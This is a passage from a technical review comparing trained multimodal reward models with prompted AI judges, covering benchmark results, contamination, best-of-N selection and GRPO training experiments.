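2. GPT-5.2 sees the reference answer and scores the candidates together on six criteria.
3. If every candidate is bad, another commercial model writes a better one with the help of the reference answer. If every candidate is good, the original model answers again from a noisy copy of the image.
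4. GPT-5.2 scores each candidate separately. A pair stays only if both rounds of scoring put its answers in the same order.

Step 4 cut the dataset from 405,000 pairs to 337,000, and the reward model's accuracy over three benchmarks rose from 76.9% to 78.7%.

The researchers added 133,000 pairs based on human choices between generated images. Each prompt contains two images and their caption, and the two answers are opposite statements, such as "Image 1 is better than Image 2" and "Image 2 is better than Image 1." In a test with 50,000 pairs, this format scored at least 10 points higher on each benchmark than treating the caption as the answer to each image.

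They also cleaned five public datasets, including RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, POVID and MM-RLHF. Several reward models voted on each pair. Among the pairs where the vote contradicted the label, the team reversed the labels of the half with the strongest disagreement. They then kept every pair whose label matched their own reward model's preference. They settled the rest by majority vote among several multimodal models, which judged each pair in both orders.

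Adding the five datasets without cleaning lowered overall accuracy from 79.4% to 75.5%, while adding them after cleaning raised it to 80.5%. But the MM-RLHF benchmark score was highest with the uncleaned data (92.9%, compared with 89.4% for the cleaned data), presumably because that benchmark comes from one of the five datasets. The cleaning is also partly circular, since a wrong label will usually survive if the reward model already makes the same mistake.

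Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also compared their pairs with existing datasets, training the same kind of reward model on each.

| Training set | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | 50,000 | 51.2% | 75.7% | 94.7% |
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 77.9% | 71.9% | 72.4% |
| VLFeedback | 317,000 | 63.4% | 74.9% | 81.8% |
| MMPR v1.2 | 337,000 | 70.9% | 64.4% | 73.5% |
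| *DT2IT-MRM* | 50,000 | 75.9% | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| *DT2IT-MRM* | 337,000 | 77.7% | 78.8% | 81.2% |

Human labels did not guarantee a good general reward model. The model trained on MM-RLHF did best on the benchmark drawn from that dataset but was close to chance on VL-RewardBench. The *DT2IT-MRM* pairs gave the most consistent results across benchmarks, and 50,000 of them worked nearly as well as 337,000.

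### Whether a reward model can be better than its labeller

A reward model trained on a prompted model's verdicts learns to reproduce them, including the wrong ones. A developer who trains a reward model because prompted judges are unreliable would therefore seem to end up with an unreliable judge that is merely cheaper to run.

Whether that happens depends on the kind of errors the labeller makes. If it picks the wrong answer at random on 24% of pairs, the reward model that best fits those labels gives the better answer a preference probability of 76%, so it still ranks every pair correctly. With enough pairs, the random errors cancel out. But if the labeller picks the longer answer whenever it can't make out the decisive detail in the image, the reward model can learn that pattern, and more labels from the same source only reinforce it. Combining several labellers helps only where their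 mistakes differ.

A test in *VLFeedback* suggests that GPT-4V's labels reflected more than a preference for its own answers. When the researchers used DPO to train a policy on pairs in which GPT-4V's answer always won, the policy's score on a perception benchmark fell from 1,439 to 1,210, partly because it wrote detailed answers where the benchmark required a set format. Training on GPT-4V's actual ratings instead raised the score to 1,540.

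The RLAIF-V results support the idea that a model can give better verdicts when the labelling task is easier. For example, a model may invent a rider in a long description but still answer correctly when asked whether anyone is on the motorcycle. Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7B policy on LLaVA-NeXT's claim checks. The policy mentioned absent objects in 10.5% of its image descriptions, compared with 12.6% for LLaVA-NeXT. They also trained a 12B model, OmniLMM, on checks of its own claims, and its rate fell from 19.4% to 4.5% without help from a stronger model. But these results are for policies rather than reward models, and the 7B policy remained well behind LLaVA-NeXT on general ability.

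*DT2IT-MRM* directly compares a reward model with its labeller. The version trained only on the 337,000 pairs labelled by GPT-5.2 scored 77.7% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 70.2% for GPT-5.2 itself. On Multimodal RewardBench, the reward model scored 78.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 75.3%. GPT-5.2 had the reference answers when it labelled the pairs but not when it took the benchmarks, so the reward model learned from better verdicts than GPT-5.2 gives without them.

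The finished reward model beat GPT-5.2 at judging general correctness (79.5% to 60.7%) and mathematics (87.0% to 78.2%), but scored lower on knowledge (75.7% to 77.5%) and coding (52.6% to 62.5%). Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute these weaknesses to limited coverage of world knowledge in the training data and a lack of pairs about code.

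## What training adds to the same starting model

A trained reward model can beat a prompted model because of its training or because it started from a better backbone. *DT2IT-MRM* reports a lead over GPT-5.2, but the model it trained was not GPT-5.2, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead came from training. To measure what training adds, researchers have to test the same backbone before and after training.

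### Six judges from one backbone

Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran a broad test of this kind before choosing a scalar design for BaseReward. They trained each kind of reward model on their default set of about 200,000 preference pairs, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the default backbone, and included a prompted model for comparison. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for the models that needed examples to imitate.

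The Multimodal RewardBench scores below are unweighted averages over seven categories. The table also shows the average without safety, because the safety results differ so much from those for the other six categories.

| Judge | Multimodal RewardBench | Safety only | Without safety | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, answers "1" or "2" | 64.4% | 77.6% | 62.2% | 53.1% |
| Scalar reward model | 64.5% | 42.9% | 68.1% | 75.6% |
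| Written critique, then a score | 63.9% | 78.5% | 61.4% | 62.8% |
| Generative judge, answers "1" or "2" | 69.3% | 75.3% | 68.3% | 73.1% |
| Generative judge, imitated reasoning | 72.5% | 95.7% | 68.6% | 64.1% |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 82.2% | 99.6% | 79.3% | 71.4% |

The first column of the paper's table, "Overall", gives 58.7% for the prompted model, 70.0% for the scalar model and 76.8% for the judge after reinforcement learning. In five of the six rows, this figure is the mean of the two benchmark averages, though it could be mistaken for a Multimodal RewardBench score. On Multimodal RewardBench, the scalar model scored only 0.1 points higher than the prompted one.

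The prompted row, labeled "Seed1.5 VL wo Training", is most likely untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B answering with only the winning digit, although the researchers never say so outright. The label could also refer to ByteDance's Seed-1.5-VL model, but the text treats Seed-1.5-VL as a method in which the judge writes only that digit.

The two judges that answer with only a digit give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in training. Training added 4.9 points on Multimodal RewardBench and 20.0 on VL-RewardBench. On Multimodal RewardBench, it helped most with general preference and mathematics, adding about ten points to each, but lowered the coding score from 59.6% to 55.5%.

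With safety left out, the scalar model and the two generative judges trained by imitation all scored between 68.1% and 68.6%, about six points above prompting, so the choice among these three designs made almost no difference. Reinforcement learning then added almost 11 points. The largest rise was in coding, from 57.4% to 79.6%, even though the researchers found no dataset that taught coding well. Reinforcement learning may have helped the judge use what the backbone already knew about code. The reinforcement learning scores match R1-Reward's published scores in every Multimodal RewardBench category, so they seem to come from the released model rather than a new training run.

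The 20-point gain on VL-RewardBench depends heavily on how the untrained model was prompted. Yang, Ma and colleagues prompted the same backbone and got 66.7%, nearly 14 points above the baseline used for that gain. Measured against their 66.7%, the gain is 8.9 points for the scalar model, 6.4 for the judge that writes a digit and 4.7 for the judge after reinforcement learning. The judge that only imitated reasoning would score below the untrained model.

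### Why the scalar model did badly on safety

The publicly released safety pairs are the social-bias questions described earlier, where the right answer is always "unclear", so a single learned tendency can determine how a model judges nearly all of them.

The scalar design doesn't by itself cause a low safety score. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained scalar models on one dataset at a time, safety accuracy was 81.7% with RLAIF-V and 97.7% with MMPR v1.2. In the same test, it was 38.2% with the default data. That data includes VLFeedback, whose labeller may favour wordy answers, so the model may have learned to reward definite answers. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

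The generative judge that writes a digit learned from the same pairs and scored 75.3%, so the data can't be the whole cause. That judge kept the word-predicting layer, which preserved the untrained model's ability to choose "unclear" on most of these pairs. A new scoring head starts without that ability and has to learn it from the preference pairs.

The researchers similarly attribute the generative judges' lead on safety and coding to knowledge in the backbone. They expected suitable training data to help a scalar model catch up. The final BaseReward model, trained on 2.8 million pairs, largely caught up on safety, scoring 81.5%. It scored 50.3% on coding, no better than guessing, which they attribute to a lack of coding pairs in the training data.

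### Whether VL-RewardBench is fair to untrained judges

Training looks much more effective on VL-RewardBench than on Multimodal RewardBench, probably largely because of how Li, Wei and colleagues built VL-RewardBench. They searched for hard pairs in all of POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, which are public datasets, and in 681 human-checked samples from VLFeedback and 6,484 from WildVision, a collection of user votes. Searching RLAIF-V created the overlap described earlier, which raises the scores of models trained on that dataset.

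The hard-pair filter lowers the untrained baseline, which widens the gap further. One of the filter models, Qwen2-VL-7B, is the direct predecessor of the backbone in the BaseReward comparison.

The benchmark's reasoning pairs offer a partial check, because they didn't come from preference datasets and the filter didn't apply to them.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
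| Prompted, answers "1" or "2" | 44.2% | 58.3% | 56.8% |
| Scalar reward model | 79.8% | 78.4% | 68.6% |
| Generative judge, answers "1" or "2" | 77.1% | 77.2% | 65.1% |

The two trained models gained 33 to 36 points on general requests, 19 to 20 on hallucination and 8 to 12 on reasoning. Some of the general requests come from VLFeedback, which is also in the training data. The reasoning gains are much closer to the six points that training added on Multimodal RewardBench when safety is excluded.

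This check isn't conclusive, because training on preference pairs may be less effective for reasoning. More data can also increase the gain, as the final BaseReward model scored 25 points higher than the prompted model on reasoning.

A more obvious problem with the MM-RLHF benchmark is that it comes from a dataset many developers train on. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report scores for InternVL3-8B both as a prompted judge and as the backbone of a scalar reward model. On the MM-RLHF benchmark, accuracy rose from 37.6% for the judge to 83.7% for the reward model. That gain is 11 times the one on Multimodal RewardBench, where accuracy rose from 63.6% to 67.7%.

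The BaseReward paper doesn't describe removing benchmark pairs from the model's training data. Removing exact duplicates would make the comparison fairer, but not completely fair, because the remaining training pairs would still share labellers and habits of wording with the benchmark.

### Trained models on newer outputs

Multimodal RewardBench 2 is less exposed to this problem, because Hu and colleagues collected new outputs and human labels. They compared several trained reward models with prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B. EditReward, which scores edited images, raised accuracy from 57.8% to 67.2%. UnifiedReward raised it from 50.4% to 59.8% on generated images, and from 53.7% to 55.1% on reasoning. The editing and reasoning results cover only single-image edits and text-only answers, the kinds of pairs these models were built for.

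The results for prompted models show how much a developer could gain without any preference training. The table gives each change in percentage points. The rows on model size and model generation use all the pairs in each task, so comparisons with the effect of training are approximate except in image generation.

| Change | Image generation | Image editing | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +9.4 | +9.4 | +1.4 |
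| Newer generation (Qwen2.5-VL-7B to Qwen3-VL-8B) | +9.0 | +4.6 | +7.1 |
| Larger model (Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 72B) | +8.7 | +7.5 | +2.5 |
| Larger model (Qwen3-VL, 8B to 32B) | +4.7 | +5.6 | +2.0 |

On image generation, switching to the next-generation backbone improved results about as much as training the old one, and on reasoning it improved them more. Training had a clear advantage only on editing, where EditReward had learned from a large set of expert labels for that exact task.

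Even the gain on image generation may have little to do with training. VQAScore scored 58.3% with the untrained model, only 1.5 points below UnifiedReward. With 1,000 pairs, a gap that small could be due to chance.

HPSv3, another trained scorer, reached 60.2% on image generation. Hu and colleagues list its backbone as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but its developers used the older Qwen2-VL-7B. HPSv3's lead over the prompted model therefore doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

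When prompted as a judge, Qwen3-VL-32B beat every trained reward model in the test except EditReward, which led it on editing by 67.2% to 66.4%. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 64.1% on image generation, and its 69.9% on reasoning was almost 15 points above UnifiedReward. GPT-5 did better than all of them, with 70.5% on image generation, 74.3% on editing and 83.8% on reasoning.

A developer could reasonably choose a prompted 32B model over a trained 7B model based on these results. Training might still improve the 32B model, but the comparison didn't include a trained version of it.

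### Whether reward models go out of date

Hu and colleagues suggest that the trained models fell behind partly because they were trained on images from old generators, some from the time of Stable Diffusion 2.1. This is plausible, since a scorer that learned to penalise extra fingers may be little help in choosing between two images with perfect hands. But they didn't test this explanation, and a reward model can also lose its lead because prompted models improve.

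*MJ-Bench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared small CLIP-based scorers with open and commercial multimodal models as judges of generated images. The small scorers gave better feedback than the open models on image quality and on whether an image matched its caption. Multimodal models were more accurate than the scorers on safety and bias, and GPT-4o was best on average.

On Multimodal RewardBench 2, PickScore, a CLIP-based scorer from 2023, still beat prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images by 8.2 points, but it lost to prompted Qwen3-VL-32B, a newer open model, by 5.5.

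*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) tests ageing more directly by comparing old and new scorers on two preference datasets. The older dataset, HPDv2, contains images from generators up to Stable Diffusion 2.0. The paper's own dataset, HPDv3, adds images from newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, along with high-quality photographs. It has 1.17 million comparisons, and 9 to 19 people judged each pair sent to annotators.

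| Scorer | Older images (HPDv2) | Newer images (HPDv3) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| PickScore (CLIP, older data) | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 (CLIP, older data) | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| CLIP trained on the new data | 82.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B trained on the new data | 80.8% | 66.3% |
| HPSv3 (Qwen2-VL-7B, new data) | 85.4% | 76.9% |

The older scorers lost 14 to 18 points on the newer images. The newer pairs are evidently harder for any CLIP-based scorer, because CLIP without preference training also lost 16.5 points, and it had no preference data to go out of date. HPSv2 beat plain CLIP by 18.2 points on the older images and 16.7 on the newer ones, so most of what it had learned still applied.

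CLIP trained on the new dataset scored 63.5% on the newer images, slightly below HPSv2. Under the same training, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 13.4 points higher than CLIP and 10.6 points higher than Qwen2-VL-2B. In this test, a better backbone mattered more than newer labels. However, the researchers used the same training settings for every backbone, and settings that suit a 7B language model may not suit CLIP.

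HPSv3 also changes the loss. The model outputs a mean and a spread for each image's score instead of a single number, and the preference probability is averaged over the range of possible scores. If one image's mean score is 2 points above the other's and there is no spread, the model gives it an 88% chance of being preferred. With a standard deviation of 2 on each score, the chance falls to about 73%. If the annotators preferred the other image, the loss is then about 1.3 instead of 2.1, so a mislabelled pair has less effect on training. The new loss raised accuracy by only 0.6 points on HPDv3 and by 2.2 on PickScore's test set.

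HPSv3's scores of 76.9% on its own dataset and 60.2% on Multimodal RewardBench 2 are hard to compare because the latter filters out easy pairs. To isolate the effect of ageing, researchers would need pairs from old and new generators that people find equally hard to judge, which neither study provides.

### Image editing: large gains from weak baselines

On Multimodal RewardBench 2, *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest case for training. Trained annotators rated edited images from 1 to 4 for instruction following and for visual quality, which produced more than 200,000 preference pairs. The model predicts a mean and a spread for each of these two scores, much as HPSv3 does for its single score, and averages the two means.

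They tested several backbones before and after this training. The two benchmarks below allow more than two verdicts, so random guessing scores 25.9% on GenAI-Bench and 33.4% on AURORA-Bench.

| Model | GenAI-Bench, prompted | GenAI-Bench, trained | AURORA-Bench, prompted | AURORA-Bench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.8% | 62.8% | 30.7% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.5% | 64.0% | 38.6% | 59.5% |
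| MiMo-VL-7B | 57.9% | 65.7% | 30.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 39.3% | – | 37.1% | – |
| GPT-5 | 59.6% | – | 47.3% | – |

The two 7B backbones were 17 points apart on GenAI-Bench when prompted and less than two points apart after training. A large gain can therefore come as much from a prompt that worked badly as from what the model learned in training. Model size made little difference. The trained 3B model was within about two points of the trained 7B Qwen model on both benchmarks, and more than 20 points ahead of the prompted 32B model.

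The gain was much smaller on a benchmark from the researchers' own data, where training raised the Qwen 7B model's accuracy on pairs from 52.7% to 57.0%. They had chosen many of these pairs because the two edits had similar scores, so there was less difference for any judge to detect. These pairs may be closer to the ones a judge would compare in best-of-N or GRPO.

Training can also make a judge worse. Wu, Jiang and colleagues trained the same 7B backbone to predict the annotators' ratings directly instead of comparing pairs. Its score on GenAI-Bench still rose, to 49.6%, but its overall score on their own benchmark fell from 29.8% for the prompted model to 22.7%, and its correlation with human ratings on ImagenHub fell from 0.19 to 0.13. The model trained to compare pairs used the same annotations, so the loss accounts for the difference between the two trained models.

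The comparison with GPT-5 depends on the benchmark too. The trained Qwen 7B model was 4.4 points ahead of GPT-5 on GenAI-Bench and 7.1 points behind on the single-image edits in Multimodal RewardBench 2. The MiMo version scored 46.8% against GPT-4o's 41.7% on edits involving text and artistic style, using images from a source outside its training data. That 5.1-point lead is less than half its lead on GenAI-Bench.

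The EditReward paper says its training data was checked and doesn't overlap with the three public benchmarks it used. That check doesn't cover Multimodal RewardBench 2, which came later. Of EditReward's 9,557 training prompts, 5,611 come from the Emu-Edit dataset, which also supplied some of Multimodal RewardBench 2's editing prompts. Multimodal RewardBench 2 took its prompts only from test splits, but this doesn't rule out an overlap, since EditReward's prompts also came from published benchmarks. Any shared prompts would have new outputs and labels, so the effect is probably smaller than for RLAIF-V and VL-RewardBench.

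### A trained judge against frontier models from 2026

Most of the commercial judges in these comparisons date from 2024 or 2025. *WorldReward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) provides a more recent test. Its model judges generated videos in which a virtual camera should follow commands such as moving forward or turning left. The model splits each pair of videos into short sections, compares the frames before and after each command, and combines the verdicts by voting.

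Qwen3.5-9B was trained on about 100,000 sections and then tested on 760 new pairs of videos. Three people judged each pair on whether the camera moved as instructed, how the video looked and how natural the motion was, and they could declare a tie.

| Judge | Camera commands | Appearance | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, prompted | 48.4% | 48.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted | 63.7% | 44.3% | 62.8% |
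| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 65.8% | 80.1% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 74.2% | 79.9% | 69.5% |
| HPSv3 | – | 73.7% | – |
| WorldReward (trained Qwen3.5-9B) | 77.6% | 81.3% | 73.0% |

Training added 29 to 33 points to the 9B model. Tripling the model's size helped with commands and motion but not with appearance. HPSv3 scores single images and predates most of these video generators, but it still did far better on appearance than either prompted Qwen model. Its training was therefore still useful on new kinds of output.

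Some of the improvement may come from learning when not to call a tie. According to the sample counts, every training sample has a winner for both camera control and visual quality. A prompted model that declared too many ties would lose accuracy even if it processed the videos correctly.

WorldReward's lead over GPT-5.5 is between 1.5 and 3.6 points, which is small for a sample of 760 pairs. On another 200 pairs, it agreed with individual human verdicts 70.3% of the time on camera control and 72.9% on visual quality. GPT-5.5 agreed 69.1% and 72.0% of the time, and these differences are well within the margin of error. It's fair to conclude that a trained 9B model matched GPT-5.5 on this narrow task. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which the study doesn't cover.

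The source of the gain is clearer than in most studies because the researchers trained a model on the labels from each stage. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the original judgements, and a model trained on them averaged 68.7% over the three measures, close to Gemini's own 68.9%. An agent based on GPT-5.5 then rechecked the judgements, opening individual images where it was unsure. Training on the corrected set raised the average to 75.9%, and human review of the agent's changes raised it to 77.3%.

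The agent changed 42% of the judgements, but two-thirds of those changes affected only the written reasons, so it changed the verdict in about 14% of cases. The small model matched a frontier model by copying it, and correcting a modest share of the labels then made it better than the frontier model.

Training on written reasons also helped WorldReward. A version trained only on the verdicts averaged 72.5%, nearly five points less than the full model. But in the BaseReward comparison, the judge that imitated reasoning scored nine points lower on VL-RewardBench than the one that wrote only a digit. WorldReward's reasons may have been more useful because they had to describe each video separately before comparing the videos, and because an agent with access to the images had checked them.

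The test used images and camera paths that were new to WorldReward, and its videos were longer than those WorldReward trained on. But the training and test videos came largely from the same group of generators, so WorldReward could have learned those generators' typical faults, an advantage the prompted models didn't have. Testing it on videos from a generator it hadn't trained on would show how much of its lead depends on familiarity with the generators.

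## Using the reward to choose answers and train a model

A judge's benchmark score is useful to a developer only if it predicts how good the policy's outputs will be. Two research teams have tested whether it does for best-of-N by having untrained judges with different scores choose among the same outputs.

### Best-of-N with untrained judges

Li, Wei and colleagues had two open 7B models each write eight answers to every question in MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions about images. Six untrained judges then compared the answers in pairs and chose one. Judges with higher VL-RewardBench scores raised accuracy more, with a correlation of 0.946 for Qwen2-VL-7B's answers and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B's. GPT-4o, the strongest judge, raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 35.7% to 52.5%.

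Hu and colleagues ran a similar test on four outside benchmarks, one for each task in Multimodal RewardBench 2. They tested a stronger and a weaker policy on each benchmark, and seven untrained judges each chose among eight outputs in a knockout tournament. The correlation between a judge's score and the quality of its choices was above 0.8 for every task and policy. When GPT-5 chose the outputs, the image generator FLUX's score rose from 73% to 79% on a set of image prompts, and GPT-4o's score rose from 32% to 45% on EMMA, a visual reasoning benchmark.

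Six or seven judges are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.914 among six judges, and from about 0.1 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.8 among seven. The results agree across policies, but they all come from the same few judges.

The exam questions also make the test easier for a strong judge. A judge that can solve a question only has to find the candidate that matches its own solution, so the test partly measures how well the judge would do on the exam. VL-RewardBench also takes some of its reasoning pairs from MMMU-Pro, which makes the two measures more closely related. A developer who can afford to have GPT-5 judge eight answers to a question could have GPT-5 answer it instead.

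### When a higher score doesn't help

In the study of scoring heads on frozen backbones, Li, Fan and colleagues found that benchmark rank did not predict which head chose better answers, and that an untrained model's likelihoods chose answers as well as the better head did. These findings and the correlations above can both be true, although they seem to conflict.

One reason is that the heads' scores span a narrower range. Untrained judges score from 28% to 67% on VL-RewardBench, while the macro averages of the 4B, 8B and 32B heads are within five points of one another. A correlation weakens when scores are closer together, because the noise stays the same size. A correlation of 0.93 across a wide range of judges would fall to about 0.53 among judges whose scores spread a quarter as far.

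An untrained judge usually scores well because it is a stronger model that reads images and reasons better, and those abilities also help it choose answers. A head trained on altered captions, however, can gain on a benchmark just by getting better at spotting inserted errors. Li, Fan and colleagues' mathematical analysis is consistent with this, because their training objective rewards an output for looking unlike the altered captions and has no term for how wrong the output is.

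Yang, Ma and colleagues also tested how well untrained judges and trained reward models choose the best of four answers. For images, they took 240 prompts from real users' conversations, had eight models answer each one, and asked people to rank the answers. Their video set has 495 questions, with answers from 19 models. Random choice would be right 25% of the time on both sets.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Best of four, images | Best of four, video |
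|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 75.0% | 87.1% | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 68.6% | 72.9% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, prompted | 67.1% | 60.8% | 49.9% |
| Molmo2-4B, prompted | 59.6% | 61.7% | 43.2% |
| Molmo2-4B, trained | 82.2% | 62.5% | 50.7% |
| R1-Reward | 71.4% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

Training raised Molmo2-4B's VL-RewardBench score by 22.6 points, probably in large part because its training data includes four of the five datasets that supplied the benchmark's filtered pairs. Its accuracy at choosing the best answer rose by 0.8 points on images and 7.5 points on video. A Qwen3-VL-4B reward model, apparently trained on a smaller set, was slightly less accurate than its untrained backbone at choosing answers on both images and video.

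Across the 11 untrained judges in the study, the correlation between scores on VL-RewardBench and the image test is about 0.7, but it falls below 0.5 without GPT-5. GPT-5's lead may also be slightly inflated. It wrote some of the answers, so any preference for its own style would have raised its score whenever people also ranked its answer first.

These candidates came from different models, which makes them easier to tell apart than several answers from one policy. A developer choosing a judge for best-of-N would learn more from testing judges on a few hundred human-labelled outputs from the policy than from any of these scores.

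### How many judgements a group needs

How much work it takes to judge a group of outputs depends on the method and the size of the group. The table assumes eight outputs per prompt, and its last column shows whether the method gives each output its own score, which GRPO requires.

| Method | 8 outputs | 256 prompts | Scores every output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 8 scores | 2,048 | Yes |
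| Every pair, in one order | 28 comparisons | 7,168 | Yes, by counting wins |
| Every pair, in both orders | 56 comparisons | 14,336 | Yes, by counting wins |
| Knockout | 7 comparisons | 1,792 | No |
| All outputs in one pass | 1 pass | 256 | Yes, with a suitable model |

Comparing two outputs usually takes longer than scoring one, because the judge has to read both and may write its reasons before giving a verdict.

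In a knockout among eight outputs, the best one has to win three matches. If the judge picks the better output 70% of the time, the best one wins the knockout about 34% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. If the judge is right 90% of the time, that rises to 73%. These figures assume the judge is equally accurate in every match, which understates the best output's chances against poor ones.

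An untrained judge can also read every answer in one prompt and pick the best. Yang, Ma and colleagues compared this with judging all six pairs of four image answers separately. GPT-5 was about as accurate with one call (87.5%) as with six (87.1%). Qwen3-VL-32B did better with one call (67.5% against 60.8%), but InternVL3-78B did much worse (52.1% against 65.0%). R1-Reward, which was trained only to compare pairs, fell from 58.8% with six calls to 40.0% with one.

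### Training with rules, with a reward model and with both

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested BaseReward as a reward for GRPO. The policy was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the prompts covered perception, charts and reasoning. Every prompt had a known answer, so the researchers could compare four ways of rewarding the eight outputs the policy wrote for each:

- Exact-match rules give 1 to an output that matches the known answer and 0 to any other.
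- R1-Reward compares the outputs in all 56 ordered pairs, and each output's reward is the sum of its results.
- BaseReward's score serves directly as the reward.
- A hybrid gives 1 to an output that matches the known answer and σ(BaseReward's score) to any other.

The sigmoid σ keeps the hybrid's reward for a wrong answer between 0 and 1. The last row of the table is the average change from the starting model across all nine of the paper's measures, including some not shown in the table.

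| Benchmark | Start | Rules | R1-Reward | BaseReward | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 43.1 | 46.3 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 47.5 |
| MMBench (general) | 77.7 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| MME-RealWorld (perception) | 45.2 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 48.3 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 61.8 | 63.1 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| LLaVA-Wild (conversation) | 82.3 | 80.3 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| WildVision (conversation) | 48.4 | 46.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
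| Average change, nine measures | – | +0.1 | +0.8 | +1.6 | +2.7 |

Rule-based rewards improved the model's mathematics but made its conversation worse. BaseReward did the reverse, and the hybrid improved both. BaseReward beat R1-Reward on every benchmark except MMBench and MathVista, although the paper says it won on all of them. R1-Reward led on those two by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, so they are effectively level there. R1-Reward was also much slower, and waiting for its rewards took up a substantial part of the training time.

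With exact-match rules, GRPO learns nothing from a group whose eight outputs are all right or all wrong. The hybrid still ranks the outputs when all eight are wrong, so the policy can learn from questions it can't yet answer. When all eight are right, the hybrid gives each a reward of 1, regardless of how well it explains the answer.

Unlike BaseReward alone, the hybrid is vulnerable to the undetermined constant in each prompt's scores. GRPO normally cancels this constant out, but the sigmoid prevents that. Suppose one of four outputs is right and the other three score −1, 0 and 1, for rewards of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. Adding 4 to every score would raise those rewards to 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. After GRPO's scaling, the right answer's lead over the best wrong one would shrink from about 1.0 to 0.4, even though the gaps between the wrong answers' scores hadn't changed. The results suggest that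 this did little harm on average.

The experiment shows that BaseReward works as a reward, and better than another trained model on most measures. It can't show that preference training was necessary, because it doesn't include a policy trained on an untrained judge's verdicts. The natural baseline would be untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is BaseReward's own backbone. Prompted as a judge and combined with the same exact-match rule, it might have achieved part of the hybrid's gain.

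### Scoring all the answers together

Most open-ended requests have no known answer to check a response against. Yang, Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train Molmo2-4B on 50,000 open-ended prompts, with rewards from their N-way model, described earlier. Molmo2-4B generated four answers to each prompt, and the N-way model scored all four together. A second set of runs used an ordinary scalar reward model, and the table shows the best of those runs.

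| Policy | WildVision, win rate | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B before GRPO | 54.6% | 92.4 | 3.98 |
| Trained with the N-way model | 60.2% | 97.0 | 4.25 |
| Trained with the scalar model | 55.8% | 91.6 | 4.17 |

The N-way model's policy also kept its performance on 24 standard benchmarks of images and video, while the other policy lost ground on several.

The scalar model's runs were unstable. The researchers tried four settings:

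1. The first updated only a small set of added weights, using a technique called LoRA. This was the most stable run and the one in the table.
2. The second used LoRA with twice as many added weights per layer. The policy ended up answering every prompt with repeated exclamation marks.
3. The third updated the whole language model. The share of answers with hallucinations rose from 39.6% to 52.1%.
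4. The fourth also updated the whole language model, but in smaller steps and with a much stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Hallucinations fell slightly, to 38.5%, but the WildVision win rate dropped to 53.4%, below where it began.

Yang, Ma and colleagues conclude that a comparative reward avoids the instability of scoring each answer in isolation. But the runs differed in more than the reward, and no scalar run used the N-way run's exact settings. The first three scalar runs used a penalty weight β of 0.02, which leaves a policy freer to drift than the N-way run's 0.05. The N-way run also updated the whole language model, while the best scalar run changed only the LoRA weights and may have had less room to improve.

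The scalar model may also have been poor. In the earlier benchmark comparison, single-answer scoring did far worse than N-way scoring with the Molmo2-4B backbone, but only slightly worse with Qwen3-VL-4B. BaseReward also scores answers one at a time, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues report no such collapse, so this design doesn't by itself make training collapse.

As further evidence of stability, the paper shows that the N-way model's reward rose steadily during training while the scalar model's stayed flat. This is weak evidence, because reward also rises when a policy exploits its reward model. The benchmark results are better evidence, but a GPT-4 model graded all three open-ended benchmarks. GPT-4V or GPT-4o also labeled some of the reward model's training pairs, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that GPT models rate highly rather than answers that people prefer.

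The N-way design's clearest advantage is speed. With four answers about a video, it was up to 3.9 times as fast as scoring each one separately, because it processes the video only once. For images, where the answers make up more of the input, it was about twice as fast.

### Learning from criticism instead of a score

An untrained judge can say what is wrong with an output as well as how good it is. Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *UniEvo-VL*, use such criticism to train an image generator, with no reward score and no preference pairs:

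1. The generator makes an image from a prompt. Asked for two red cups, for example, it draws three.
2. A multimodal model acting as critic points out the extra cup and rewrites the prompt to stress that there should be exactly two. If it finds nothing wrong, training skips the image.
3. A slowly updated copy of the generator receives the rewritten prompt, while the generator itself sees only the original. An image generator works by removing noise in steps, and training moves its prediction at the early steps closer to the copy's.

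For one step, the loss is proportional to

‖prediction from the original prompt − copy's prediction from the rewritten prompt‖²

The generator therefore learns to draw what it would have drawn with better instructions, so users don't need to write those instructions themselves. A score of 2 out of 5 would have indicated only that something was wrong.

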